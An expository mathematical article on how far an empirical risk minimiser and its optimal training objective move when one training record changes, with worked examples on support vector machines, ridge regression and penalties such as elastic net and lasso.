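# How far an empirical risk minimiser moves when its training data change

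## The problem, the notation and the basic comparison

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way of fitting a statistical or machine-learning model to data. It chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss over a training sample, where the loss measures how badly the parameters fit one record. Least-squares regression, logistic regression and support vector machines all work this way, though support vector machines add a penalty on large parameters. A different sample generally gives different parameters, and perturbation analysis, a part of optimisation theory, bounds how different they can be.

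Suppose five parcels took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days to arrive, and the model is a single number w, the predicted delivery time. With the loss ½(w − z)² for a parcel that took z days, the average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 4, where it equals 5. Suppose the 10 was a typing error for 5. The corrected sample has mean 3 and lowest average loss 1, so correcting one record reduces the fitted parameter by 1 and the lowest average loss by 4.

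If the loss is the absolute error, the minimiser is the median instead of the mean. The median of the parcels is 3 both before and after the correction, so the fitted parameter does not move. In other samples, a single change can move the median across the whole range of the data. The median of 51 zeros and 50 ones is 0, but changing one zero to a one moves it to 1. The same jump occurs with 500,001 zeros and 500,000 ones. In the smaller example, the lowest average loss is 50/101 both before and after the change, so a minimiser can move far even when the minimum loss stays the same.

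### The sample as a parameter

Write S for the training sample z_1, ..., z_n and S' for the changed sample. The two are neighbouring when they differ in exactly one record, which is also how Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, use the word. If ℓ(w, z) is the loss of the parameter w on the record z, the objective is

F_S(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(w, z_1) + ... + ℓ(w, z_n)] + r(w).

The last term is the regulariser, a penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The regulariser may be zero. The minimiser set M(S) contains every parameter at which F_S is lowest, and the optimal value V(S) is that lowest value. If M(S) has a single member, w_S denotes it. If it has several, a fitting procedure needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the one with the smallest norm.

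Optimisation theory has a general form for problems like this. Bonnans and Shapiro (2000), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis*, consider the minimisation of a function f(x, u) over x, where u is a parameter of the problem that may itself vary. The vocabulary clashes with that of statistics, since the statistician's parameter w is the unknown x here and the sample is u. A list of records is also an awkward thing to vary, because nobody can add two lists or take a small step from one to another. The usual way round this is to replace the list by its empirical measure, which puts weight 1/n on each record. Measures do add and subtract. *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020), a paper on releasing statistics without exposing individuals, takes this route: the new empirical measure is the old one plus a difference measure, and the loss averaged over that difference measure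 is the change in the objective,

D(w) = F_S'(w) − F_S(w).

This is the difference function. If S' replaces the record z by z' and leaves the rest alone, the other n − 1 losses cancel and

D(w) = [ℓ(w, z') − ℓ(w, z)] / n.

The regulariser also cancels if it is the same function of w for both samples. It does not cancel if the analyst tunes its weight on each sample, or if its weight depends on n and the two samples differ in size. For the parcels, D(w) = w − 7.5.

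Three quantities measure the effect of the change. The most obvious is the distance ‖w' − w‖ between a minimiser w of the old objective and a minimiser w' of the new one. The second is the difference V(S') − V(S) between the two lowest values, which matters to anyone who reports or compares training losses. The third is the norm ‖w‖ of a minimiser, which involves only one sample but is useful for two reasons. First, two minimisers in a ball of radius B are at most 2B apart, however the data changed. Second, some losses behave well only on a bounded region, so we must bound the minimisers before comparing them. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) need a norm bound for this second reason when they treat regularised least squares in *Stability and Generalization*.

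### Curvature, growth and slope

How far a minimiser can move depends on the shape of the objective and on how quickly the losses vary. The following conditions describe both.

| Term | Definition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| ε-minimiser | F_S(w) ≤ V(S) + ε | A point at most ε above the floor of the valley |
| Convex objective | F(tu + (1 − t)w) ≤ tF(u) + (1 − t)F(w) for t between 0 and 1 | The straight line between two points of the graph never dips below the graph |
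| Strong convexity λ | F(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖² is still convex | A bowl that curves upward at least as fast as a parabola |
| Quadratic growth λ | F_S(w) ≥ V(S) + (λ/2) × (distance from w to M(S))² | A valley that may have a flat floor, with walls at least as steep as a parabola |
| Lipschitz constant L | ℓ(u, z) − ℓ(w, z) ≤ L‖u − w‖ for all u, w and z | A loss whose slope never exceeds L |

Convexity rules out false minima: any local minimum is a global one, and the minimisers form a convex set, as Still (2018), in *Lectures on Parametric Optimization*, recalls. It does not rule out a flat floor. Strong convexity does. A strongly convex objective on a Euclidean space has exactly one minimiser, and it satisfies

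F_S(u) ≥ V(S) + (λ/2)‖u − w_S‖² for every u.

The parcel objective with squared loss is F_S(w) = 5 + ½(w − 4)², so λ = 1. The ½-minimisers of F_S are the numbers from 3 to 5.

Quadratic growth keeps the displayed inequality but measures distance to the whole set of minimisers, so it makes sense when there are many. For example, the objective ½(w_1 + w_2 − 1)² is minimised at every point on the line w_1 + w_2 = 1, and it equals the squared distance to that line. It therefore has quadratic growth with λ = 2, but it is not strongly convex because it has no curvature along the line. Least-squares problems with more parameters than records also have quadratic growth without strong convexity. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume growth of this kind to allow several minimisers.

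The absolute error is Lipschitz with L = 1. The squared error is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope grows with the error, so a bound on the norm is needed. Attouch and Wets (1988), in *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, define strong convexity by subtracting γ‖w‖², and Bousquet and Elisseeff use the penalty λ‖w‖², so their constants γ and λ are each half of the λ used here.

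### The comparison inequality

Let w minimise F_S and let w' minimise F_S'. On the new sample w' does at least as well as w, so

F_S'(w') ≤ F_S'(w).

Write F_S' as F_S + D on both sides and rearrange:

**F_S(w') − F_S(w) ≤ D(w) − D(w').**

So the new minimiser is an ε-minimiser of the old objective, with ε = D(w) − D(w'). The proof uses neither convexity nor derivatives, and it holds for any number of changed records. For the parcels, w = 4 and w' = 3, so the right-hand side is (4 − 7.5) − (3 − 7.5) = 1, and the left-hand side is ½.

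The missing half is easy to find. On the old sample w does at least as well as w', which gives a second inequality of the same kind, and the two gaps together make up the right-hand side exactly:

[F_S(w') − F_S(w)] + [F_S'(w) − F_S'(w')] = D(w) − D(w').

Both brackets are nonnegative. The comparison inequality comes from dropping the second one. Keeping both tightens the bound by a factor of two when both objectives curve upward equally fast.

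Only differences of D appear on the right-hand side. If the new record had added the same large amount to the loss at every w, the optimal value would have changed but the minimisers would not have moved. For the parcels, D is −3.5 at the old mean and −4.5 at the new one. The lowest loss fell by 4 because of the size of these values, and the mean shifted because they differ by 1.

So far nothing limits the distance between w and w'. In the sample of 51 zeros and 50 ones, the old objective rises from 50/101 at w = 0 to only 51/101 at w = 1. The new median, w' = 1, is therefore nearly as good as the old one on the old sample, and it still lies at the opposite end of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, names this as the core difficulty with empirical risk minimisers: where the objective is nearly flat, a small change in one term of the average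 can send the minimiser a long way along the valley. Curvature prevents it. If F_S is strongly convex, then

(λ/2)‖w' − w‖² ≤ F_S(w') − F_S(w) ≤ D(w) − D(w'),

and a small gap in the objective forces a small distance. Under quadratic growth the same chain bounds the distance from w' to the nearest point of M(S), which is weaker, since a selection rule may have picked some other point of M(S). To see the effect of curvature, add the penalty 0.05w² to the objective for the zeros and ones, which makes λ = 0.1. The old minimiser stays at 0. The new one is now 1/10.1, or about 0.1, where before it was 1. The penalty cancels in D, so the perturbation is the same as before and the whole improvement comes from the left-hand side of the chain.

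The bound from the chain also depends on how one measures the size of D. If D lies between −η and η everywhere, then D(w) − D(w') is at most 2η, and the distance is at most 2√(η/λ). If D is Lipschitz with constant K, then D(w) − D(w') is at most K‖w' − w‖, one factor of the distance cancels, and the distance is at most 2K/λ. The second bound is usually much better. When one record changes and the losses are L-Lipschitz, K is 2L/n, so the second bound shrinks like 1/n, whereas the first shrinks only like 1/√n when η is of order 1/n.

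Attouch and Wets measure the difference between two functions roughly by height, using the gap inside a ball between the regions on and above their graphs. They show that, under quadratic growth, the distance between minimisers is at most of the order of the square root of this gap. They also show that this order cannot be improved in general by constructing, for small θ, two convex functions that differ by at most θ² and have minimisers θ apart. This example is consistent with the bound from the slope, because the difference between the two functions has slope 2θ between the minimisers, so a bound proportional to the slope also gives a distance of order θ.

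Attouch and Wets themselves obtain the faster rate for linear perturbations. Adding a linear function of slope v to a λ-strongly convex objective moves its minimiser by at most ‖v‖/λ. The parcels attain this bound, with slope 1, λ = 1 and a shift of 1. For smooth losses, *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a gradient version as a classical lemma: the distance from any point to the minimiser is at most the norm of the gradient at that point divided by λ. At w' the gradient of F_S' vanishes, so the gradient of F_S is minus that of D, and w' is at most ‖∇D(w')‖/λ from the minimiser of F_S.

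### Where the tools come from

Researchers in optimisation and in learning theory built up these arguments side by side from the 1970s on, for different purposes.

In optimisation, this subject is called parametric optimisation. According to Still, its main question is whether a perturbed problem has a minimiser near the original one, and whether that minimiser and the optimal value vary continuously or even differentiably. Most of the results that Still counts as classical date from the 1980s and 1990s. Anthony Fiacco's early book on the subject relied on the implicit function theorem, which requires smooth problems. But the minimiser need not vary smoothly. Still gives a problem in two variables where it moves along a straight line as the parameter grows, then stops at a corner of the permitted region, while the optimal value has no kink there. As a rule of thumb, the value may behave better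 than the minimiser, and the zeros and ones are an extreme case. An earlier survey by Bonnans and Shapiro, *Optimization Problems with perturbations*, accordingly puts the value first and bases its methods on upper and lower estimates of it.

In the first part of their 1988 work, Attouch and Wets observed that most stability results were topological: they established that solutions vary continuously but gave no rate. The few quantitative results covered special perturbations of special problems, partly because nobody had a convenient distance between two optimisation problems. Attouch and Wets proposed using the gap between the regions above graphs. This distance covers changes in the constraints as well as in the objective, which makes it general, but it gives a slower rate because it makes no use of the special form of D. Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with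 decisions under uncertainty, also needs rates. It commonly replaces an expected cost with an average over sampled scenarios, and minimising that average is empirical risk minimisation.

Learning theorists took up the question while studying prediction error. In 1978 Rogers and Wagner related the reliability of the leave-one-out error, an estimate that tests a model on each record after fitting it to the others, to how much the fitted model changes when one record is removed. This kind of argument was attractive because it depends on how a method searches for a model rather than on how many models it could have chosen, so it suits nearest-neighbour rules, whose space of possible classifiers is too rich for the usual measures of complexity.

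Bousquet and Elisseeff explicitly connected this line of work to perturbation analysis, citing Bonnans and Shapiro's survey in their introduction. Their notion of uniform stability requires that changing one record alter the loss on any possible record by at most a fixed amount, and they used it to bound the error on new data. Their proof adds the two optimality inequalities above, but they remove a record instead of replacing it and still divide by the original number of records, n, so D is minus the missing loss divided by n. They also compare each minimiser with a point part of the way towards the other, so that convexity of the losses eliminates every term except those from the regulariser and the missing record. All the curvature then comes from the regulariser. Plain empirical risk minimisation has none in general, and Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that a method must depart significantly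 from it to be stable in their sense.

More recent papers borrow in both directions. Spokoiny (2025), in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, gives expansions with explicit error terms for the change in the solution and the value, intended partly for use in statistics and machine learning. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen take their definition of stability from Bousquet and Elisseeff. For Lipschitz losses, however, they assume quadratic growth around the minimiser set instead of the strong convexity that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed in 2009, so they need not assume that the selected minimiser is itself stable.

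## One record replaced in a regularised model

For the sample of 51 zeros and 50 ones, the penalty 0.05w² cut the movement of the minimiser from 1 to about 0.1. More generally, suppose the loss on every record is convex and L-Lipschitz in w, and the regulariser is (λ/2)‖w‖² with the same λ for both samples. The objective is then λ-strongly convex, and replacing one of the n records moves its minimiser w_S by at most 2L/(λn).

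The proof is short, but it uses a Lipschitz constant for the loss, so for squared error we must first bound the norm of the minimiser.

### The norm of the minimiser

At the minimum, the slope of the average loss and the slope of the regulariser cancel. For differentiable losses this means

λw_S = −(1/n) [∇ℓ(w_S, z_1) + ... + ∇ℓ(w_S, z_n)].

Every gradient on the right has length at most L, so their average does too, and

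**‖w_S‖ ≤ L/λ.**

The same equation holds for losses with kinks, such as the absolute error, if subgradients replace gradients. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the graph at the given point and is never above the graph.

A second bound needs no Lipschitz constant. Let R(0) be the average loss at w = 0. If the losses are never negative, then

(λ/2)‖w_S‖² ≤ F_S(w_S) ≤ F_S(0) = R(0),

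and so **‖w_S‖ ≤ √(2R(0)/λ)**. Bousquet and Elisseeff use this argument, which does not require convexity. Convexity improves the constant. Strong convexity gives R(0) ≥ V(S) + (λ/2)‖w_S‖², and V(S) is itself at least (λ/2)‖w_S‖², so the norm is at most √(R(0)/λ).

Which bound is smaller depends on λ. Support vector machines, for example, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) for a label y of +1 or −1. If the feature vectors x have length at most 1, then L = 1 and R(0) = 1. With λ = 0.01, the first bound is 100, the second is about 14, and the second bound's convex version is 10. With λ = 10, the first bound is 0.1 and the other two are larger.

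If the target y satisfies |y| ≤ B, the squared loss ½(w·x − y)² has the unbounded gradient (w·x − y)x, so the bound L/λ is not available. The second bound is, because R(0) is at most B²/2, and it gives ‖w_S‖ ≤ B/√λ for every sample. If also ‖x‖ ≤ κ, a prediction from inside this ball has size at most κB/√λ, and its error is at most B + κB/√λ. On the ball, then, the squared loss is Lipschitz with

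L = κB(1 + κ/√λ).

This is enough because the proof compares losses only at the minimisers for the two samples, and both minimisers lie in the ball.

### The movement bound

Write w for w_S, w' for w_S', and d for the distance between them. Recall that the two optimality gaps, F_S(w') − F_S(w) and F_S'(w) − F_S'(w'), add up to D(w) − D(w'). Both objectives are λ-strongly convex, so each gap is at least (λ/2)d² and their sum is at least λd². Since D is the difference between two L-Lipschitz losses, divided by n, it changes by at most (2L/n)d between w and w'. Therefore

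λd² ≤ D(w) − D(w') ≤ (2L/n)d,

and dividing by λd gives

**‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).**

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and the same proof works in infinite dimensions. The bound also implies that the loss on any possible record changes by at most 2L²/(λn), so the method is uniformly stable.

The bound depends on λ and n only through their product, so more data tightens it only if λ does not shrink as fast as 1/n. Some support vector machine software minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses. Dividing that objective by Cn gives the form used here with λ = 1/(Cn), and the bound becomes 2CL for any sample size.

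In the present notation, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is L/(λn), half the bound for replacement, because they remove a record and still divide the remaining losses by n. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, which doubles the bound. The bound also doubles if the analyst removes a record and divides by n − 1. D is then 1/n times the difference between the average loss on the remaining records and the loss on the missing one, so its Lipschitz constant is again 2L/n.

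### An example that attains the bound

Let the loss be zw, where w is a single number and each record z is +1 or −1. This loss is convex and has L = 1. Take λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, with 600 records equal to +1 and 400 equal to −1, so that their mean is 0.2. The objective is

F_S(w) = 0.2w + 0.05w²,

and its minimiser is −0.2/0.1 = −2. Now replace one +1 by −1. The mean falls to 0.198 and the minimiser becomes −1.98. It has moved by 0.02, and the bound is 2 × 1/(0.1 × 1000) = 0.02, so nobody can improve the constant 2 in general. (The lowest objective value rises from −0.2 to −0.19602.)

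The example behaves like a balance of forces. Each record pushes w with force 1/1000, to the left for +1 and to the right for −1, while the penalty acts as a spring of stiffness 0.1 that pulls w towards zero. Reversing one push changes the total force by 0.002, which moves w by 0.002/0.1 = 0.02.

If all 1000 records were +1, the minimiser would be −10, and its norm would equal the first norm bound, L/λ. The second norm bound fails for the actual records because zw can be negative. R(0) is zero, but the minimiser is −2.

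In most problems the minimiser moves less than the bound allows, for either of two reasons. The gradients of the old and new records seldom have maximum length and opposite directions, and the losses usually add some curvature or kinks. In the penalised sample of zeros and ones, the bound is 2/(0.1 × 101), or about 0.2, and the minimiser moves half that distance. The two gradients do have maximum length and opposite directions in this example, but the old objective has a kink at zero, and half of the change in gradient is used up in overcoming it before the minimiser moves.

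### When only one objective grows quadratically

The factor 2 requires a quadratic lower bound on both gaps. If an analyst can show that F_S grows quadratically around w_S but knows nothing similar about F_S', the second gap adds nothing to the lower bound on their sum. That bound drops from λd² to (λ/2)d², and the distance is at most 4L/(λn).

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain this constant too. Although they assume quadratic growth for every sample, they do not get 2L/(λn), because the two gaps control different distances. Let u be a minimiser of the old objective and v the nearest minimiser of the new one. The new objective's growth controls the distance from u to v. The old objective's growth controls only the distance from v to the nearest old minimiser, which may be much closer to v than u is, or may be v itself.

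The larger constant is not just a weakness of the proof. Take the objective

F_S(w) = max(0.05w², 0.002w).

F_S has its minimum of 0 at w = 0 and never goes below 0.05w², so it has quadratic growth with λ = 0.1. Between 0 and 0.04 it is a straight line. Adding the perturbation from the running example, D(w) = −0.002w, gives a new objective that is 0 from 0 to 0.04 and positive elsewhere. A selection rule that takes the largest minimiser picks 0.04, which is 4L/(λn) from the old minimiser and twice as far as strong convexity would allow. The minimiser can move this far because F_S has no curvature on the straight piece, even though it stays above the parabola as quadratic growth requires.

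### The gradient at the old minimiser

If the new objective is strongly convex, knowing that much about one objective is enough for the better constant, thanks to the lemma that bounds the distance to a minimiser by a gradient norm. *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (2026) gives a short proof of the lemma, and uses it to study how far a minimiser moves when one record is left out. For a differentiable, λ-strongly convex function F with minimiser m, and any point u,

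λ‖u − m‖² ≤ (∇F(u) − ∇F(m)) · (u − m).

The gradient at m is zero, and the inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

‖u − m‖ ≤ ‖∇F(u)‖/λ.

Now let F be the new objective and u the old minimiser w_S, where the new gradient is just the gradient of D:

**‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S'(w_S)‖/λ = ‖∇ℓ(w_S, z') − ∇ℓ(w_S, z)‖/(λn).**

If the losses are L-Lipschitz, the difference between the two gradients has length at most 2L, so the theorem follows again. In the running example the gradients are −1 and +1, so the formula gives 0.02.

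With this form, an analyst can bound the effect of a replacement using only the old fit and two gradients, without refitting the model or finding a worst-case value of L. If the old model fits both records well, so that both gradients are small at w_S, replacing one with the other moves the minimiser very little, even if L is large.

### Height instead of slope

Without a useful Lipschitz constant, only the slower rate of 1/√n is available. If the losses lie between 0 and M, then D lies between −M/n and M/n, and the two gaps give

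d ≤ √(2M/(λn)).

In the running example, the minimisers always lie between −10 and 10, where D(w) = −0.002w lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Using the height alone gives λd² ≤ 0.04, so d is at most about 0.63, while the true movement is 0.02. Getting a bound of 0.02 from the height alone would take a million records instead of a thousand.

A bound on the height of D is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it allows D to fall by its full range over a very short distance. Under a Lipschitz bound, D changes little between nearby points, so a small movement can bring only a small gain. The square root is still needed when only the gap in the objective is known. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use it for training that ends with an error ε in the objective, which puts the result within √(2ε/λ) of a minimiser.

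### Support vector machines and ridge regression

Bousquet and Elisseeff apply their version of the theorem to models in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a space of functions f, possibly infinite-dimensional, in which the prediction f(x) is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), where k is the kernel. Linear models are the simplest case. If k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x, which for a linear model means ‖x‖ ≤ κ, then |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖. A loss that changes by at most σ per unit change in the prediction is therefore Lipschitz in f with constant L = σκ.

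For support vector machines, σ = 1 both for the hinge loss in classification and for the usual regression loss, which is zero up to a tolerance and then grows linearly with the error. Replacing one record moves the fitted function by at most 2κ/(λn) and its prediction at any point by at most 2κ²/(λn). With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, no prediction changes by more than 0.02.

These results leave out the intercept b, a constant that most support vector machines add to the prediction without penalising it. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include it. A small example shows that no bound of order 1/n can cover the intercept for every sample. If 101 records have features that are all zero, and 51 are labelled +1 and 50 are labelled −1, the prediction is b alone. For b between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 1 − b/101, so the best intercept is 1. If one positive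 record is relabelled as negative, the best intercept becomes −1. The change is just as large in a bigger sample where positive records outnumber negative ones by one. The analyst can avoid the problem by penalising b like any other coefficient, which is equivalent to adding a feature that always equals 1.

Ridge regression combines the squared loss with the squared norm. Halving both terms does not change the minimiser, so here Bousquet and Elisseeff's λ agrees with the λ in this section. For targets between 0 and B, they take the slope of (f(x) − y)² to be at most 2B. That is correct as long as no error exceeds B, but ridge predictions can fall outside the range of the targets. Their norm bound allows predictions as large as κB/√λ in absolute value, so the bound on the slope should be 2B(1 + κ/√λ).

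The difference matters even in a simple case with one feature, κ = B = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. All records but one have x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the remaining record has x = 1 and y = 0. The fitted coefficient is about 4.975. Replacing the odd record with another copy of the common one raises the coefficient to 5 and the squared error at x = 1, y = 0 from about 24.75 to 25, a change of 0.25. The published constant, doubled to cover a replacement, allows a change of only 0.04. With the corrected slope, the limit is 4.84. The correction keeps the rate 1/n, but when λ is small, the bound on the movement of the minimiser grows like λ^(−3/2) instead of 1/λ.

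The theorem is also loose on these records. With the corrected L = 11, it limits the coefficient's movement to 0.22, while the actual movement is 0.025. The gradient form gives a tighter bound of 0.050 because it uses the errors on the two records involved instead of the largest possible error. The remaining factor of two between this bound and the actual movement comes from the curvature of the squared loss, which averages 0.01 in this sample, as much as the penalty contributes.

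### Other penalties

The proof uses no property of the squared norm except its strong convexity. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability of non-unique convex Empirical Risk* (2026) notes that adding λ times any α-strongly convex penalty makes the objective λα-strongly convex. With such a penalty, the movement bound becomes 2L/(λαn).

Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, state a weaker requirement. For a penalty P, they ask that

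P(w) + P(w') − 2P((w + w')/2) ≥ C‖w − w'‖^ξ

for some C > 0 and ξ > 1. The left-hand side measures how far P dips at the midpoint between the two minimisers. The resulting movement is of order n^(−1/(ξ−1)), so ordinary strong convexity, with ξ = 2, gives 1/n, while a flatter penalty with ξ = 3 gives only 1/√n. The inequality has to hold only at the two minimisers. It is therefore enough for the penalty to be strongly convex on a ball that contains both, and a norm bound supplies the ball, as it did for squared loss.

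Wibisono and colleagues give the elastic net as one example. Its penalty is λ(Σ a_j|w_j| + μ‖w‖²) with weights a_j ≥ 0, a weighted sum of absolute values plus a multiple of the squared norm. The squared norm supplies curvature 2λμ, and the absolute values do not reduce it because they are convex. The minimiser therefore moves by at most L/(λμn). Wibisono and colleagues get twice this bound because they compare the two minimisers with their midpoint. Using comparison points close to each minimiser gives the smaller constant.

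Their other example is the penalty λΣ|w_j|^p with p between 1 and 2. For p < 2 its curvature in each coordinate, λp(p − 1)|w_j|^(p−2), tends to zero as the coefficient grows, so the penalty is not strongly convex on the whole space. But if the loss at w = 0 lies between 0 and b for every record, the minimiser has norm at most (b/λ)^(1/p), and inside that ball the curvature has a positive lower limit. The movement is then at most

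2L(b/λ)^((2−p)/p) / (p(p − 1)λn).

The bound is still proportional to 1/n, but the constant grows quickly as p approaches 1. With b/λ = 10, the bound for p = 1.1 is about 120 times the bound for p = 2.

The distance need not be Euclidean either. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider methods that fit a probability distribution over a set of base models, with a penalty of λ times its relative entropy to a fixed distribution. Relative entropy is at least half the square of the total absolute difference between two distributions, so it has curvature 1 in that distance. If every base model's loss lies between 0 and M, one replacement moves the fitted distribution by at most 2M/(λn).

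The lasso penalty, the sum of absolute values alone, has no curvature, so the theorem does not cover it. Wibisono and colleagues left open whether their condition is necessary, but they cited a result by Xu, Mannor and Caramanis which indicates that this penalty cannot give uniform stability. For example, suppose a model with one coefficient w is fitted using the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yw) and the penalty 0.101|w| to 1000 labels, of which 551 are +1 and 449 are −1. Between 0 and 1 the average loss falls with slope 0.102 and the penalty rises with slope 0.101, so the minimiser is 1. If one label changes from +1 to −1, the average loss falls with slope only 0.100, and the minimiser moves to 0.

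Adding 0.05w² turns the penalty into an elastic net. The old minimiser becomes 0.01 and the new one stays at 0, so the movement falls from 1 to 0.01, within the limit of 0.02 for λ = 0.1. *Elastic-Net Regularization in Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same trade-off in two dimensions. The squared term makes the solution stable under resampling, but fewer samples give a sparse solution, with some coefficients exactly zero, than under the lasso.

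## The change in the lowest training objective

In the lasso example, relabelling one of 1000 records moved the fitted coefficient from 1 to 0 but raised the lowest value of the objective only from 0.999 to 1. The change in the lowest value is easier to bound than the change in the minimiser because the bound doesn't require curvature. It follows from substituting each dataset's minimiser into the other dataset's objective.

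Let w minimise F_S and let w' minimise F_S'. On the new sample, the old parameter w cannot do better than the minimum, so

V(S') ≤ F_S'(w) = V(S) + D(w).

On the old sample, w' cannot do better than the minimum either, so

V(S) ≤ F_S(w') = V(S') − D(w').

Together these give

**D(w') ≤ V(S') − V(S) ≤ D(w).**

For the parcels, D(w) = w − 7.5 and the mean falls from 4 to 3, so the change in value must lie between D(3) = −4.5 and D(4) = −3.5, and it is −4. In the running example with L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, D(w) = −0.002w and the minimiser moves from −2 to −1.98. The bounds are D(−1.98) = 0.00396 and D(−2) = 0.004, and the value rises by 0.00398, from −0.2 to −0.19602.

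The proof works for any number of changed records and allows constraints on the parameters, as long as the same constraints apply to both samples. If there are several minimisers, the bound holds for every choice of w and w'. If there are none because the objective approaches its infimum without reaching it, the change in the infimum still lies between the lowest and highest values of D. In the terms used in *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (2026), the map from a bounded function to its infimum is 1-Lipschitz when the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values at the same point.

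The estimates in Bonnans and Shapiro's survey, *Optimization Problems with Perturbations*, extend this idea to much harder constrained problems, including some where the usual Lagrange multipliers do not exist.

### Bounded losses

If every loss lies between 0 and M, then replacing one record gives a D that lies between −M/n and M/n everywhere. Hence

**|V(S') − V(S)| ≤ M/n.**

The bound on this change holds without convexity or curvature, and the minimiser need not be unique. For example, suppose a classifier's loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Changing one record then changes the smallest number of training errors achievable within the class of classifiers by at most one. This holds for decision trees and neural networks as well as linear rules, although finding that smallest number may be very hard.

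The constant cannot be smaller. Suppose some classifier fits the whole sample, and two records have identical features and the same label. Relabelling one of them means that no classifier can fit both, so the lowest error rate rises from 0 to 1/n.

A loss that is unbounded over the whole parameter space may still be bounded at the minimisers, and the two-sided bound depends on D only at those points. For the support vector machine with λ = 0.01 and no intercept, the minimisers have norm at most 10, so their hinge loss on any record is at most 11. Replacing one record therefore changes the optimal value by at most 11/n.

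Squared error without a penalty has no such limit. If the typing error in the parcel data had been 1000 instead of 10, correcting it would have reduced the lowest average loss from 79,601 to 1. *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning* (2020) studies the corresponding problem for expected loss, where the data distribution changes. When the data are unbounded, the stability of the lowest expected loss depends jointly on the tails of the distribution and on how fast the cost function and the kernel grow.

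An arbitrarily small change in the features can change the lowest training objective by a fixed amount if the parameters are unbounded. Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026), in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability*, consider the objective ½(εw − 1)², which arises when every record has feature ε and target 1. For any ε > 0 the lowest value is 0, at w = 1/ε. At ε = 0 the objective is ½ everywhere, so the lowest value jumps by ½ however small ε was. Restricting w to a fixed bounded interval removes the jump. More generally, they prove that the lowest value is continuous if the minimisers stay in a bounded region and the convex objectives converge in Mosco's sense, a form of convergence designed for minimisation problems.

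### Accuracy of the first-order estimate

The upper bound D(w) is also an estimate of the change, and a cheap one: it takes only the old fit and its losses on the two records. Its accuracy depends on curvature. When the movement bound 2L/(λn) applies, the width of the interval is at most the Lipschitz constant of D times that bound:

D(w) − D(w') ≤ (2L/n) × 2L/(λn) = **4L²/(λn²).**

The running example attains this, since 0.004 − 0.00396 = 0.00004 = 4/(0.1 × 1000²).

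The error of D(w) is at most half the width. This error equals F_S'(w) − V(S'), the amount by which the old parameter's objective on the new sample exceeds the minimum. It is one of two optimality gaps that add up to D(w) − D(w'). The other gap is at least (λ/2)d², where d = ‖w' − w‖, so the error is at most (2L/n)d − (λ/2)d². This bound is largest at d = 2L/(λn), where it equals 2L²/(λn²). In the running example it is 0.00002, which is again the exact error. For the support vector machine above with n = 10,000, one replacement could change the lowest training objective by as much as 0.0011, but D(w) differs from the actual change by at most 0.000002.

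Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use the same formula for the error under quadratic growth, where the error may be as large as 8L²/(λn²). The error reaches this larger bound in the earlier example with a straight piece if the old and new objectives swap places. The old minimiser is then 0.04, where the new objective max(0.05w², 0.002w) equals 0.00008, while its minimum is 0. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen need the estimate to compare the effects of making two replacements separately and making them together, which is a step towards bounding the error on new data.

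Without a growth condition, the estimate can fail completely. In the sample of 51 zeros and 50 ones, changing a zero to a one gives D(0) = 1/101 at the old median and D(1) = −1/101 at the new median. The interval between these values is as wide as losses between 0 and 1 permit, yet the lowest training objective does not change.

### The envelope theorem

There is a more general reason why the old minimiser predicts the new value so well. Instead of replacing the record at once, replace it gradually, and let

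v(t) = the lowest value of F_S + tD, for t between 0 and 1.

At stage t the old record has weight (1 − t)/n and the new one has weight t/n, so v(0) = V(S) and v(1) = V(S').

For any fixed parameter u, the objective F_S(u) + tD(u) is a straight line in t with slope D(u). The optimal value v(t) is the minimum of these lines at t. A minimum of straight lines is concave, so the slope of v never increases as t grows. This holds even if the losses are not convex.

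Now let w_t be a minimiser at stage t. Its line touches the graph of v at t and lies on or above it everywhere else. If v has a derivative at t, the line must therefore be the tangent, and

**v'(t) = D(w_t).**

This is the envelope theorem, a standard tool in economics. The minimiser moves as t changes, but its movement does not affect the value to first order, because the objective is already at its lowest there.

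Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, show that the formula holds wherever the value is differentiable, without any structure on the set of choices. *Adversarial-Residual-Coarse-Graining* (2019), which uses the theorem to fit simplified models of molecules, cautions that one must first know that the derivative exists. Here concavity nearly settles that, since a concave function has a derivative at all but countably many t. If a minimiser exists at every stage, integrating the formula gives

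V(S') − V(S) = ∫₀¹ D(w_t) dt.

The change in value is the average of D along the path. Since D(w_t) never increases, this average lies between D(w') and D(w), which is the two-sided bound again. In the running example, w_t = −2 + 0.02t, so the slope falls steadily from 0.004 to 0.00396 and its average is the midpoint, 0.00398.

In the example of zeros and ones with no penalty, v has no derivative at t = ½. The median stays at 0 until t = ½ and then jumps to 1. Over the first half of the path v rises from 50/101 to ½, and over the second half it falls back to 50/101. At t = ½ every number from 0 to 1 is a minimiser. The slope of v just before this point is the largest value of D among these minimisers, 1/101, and the slope just after it is the smallest, −1/101.

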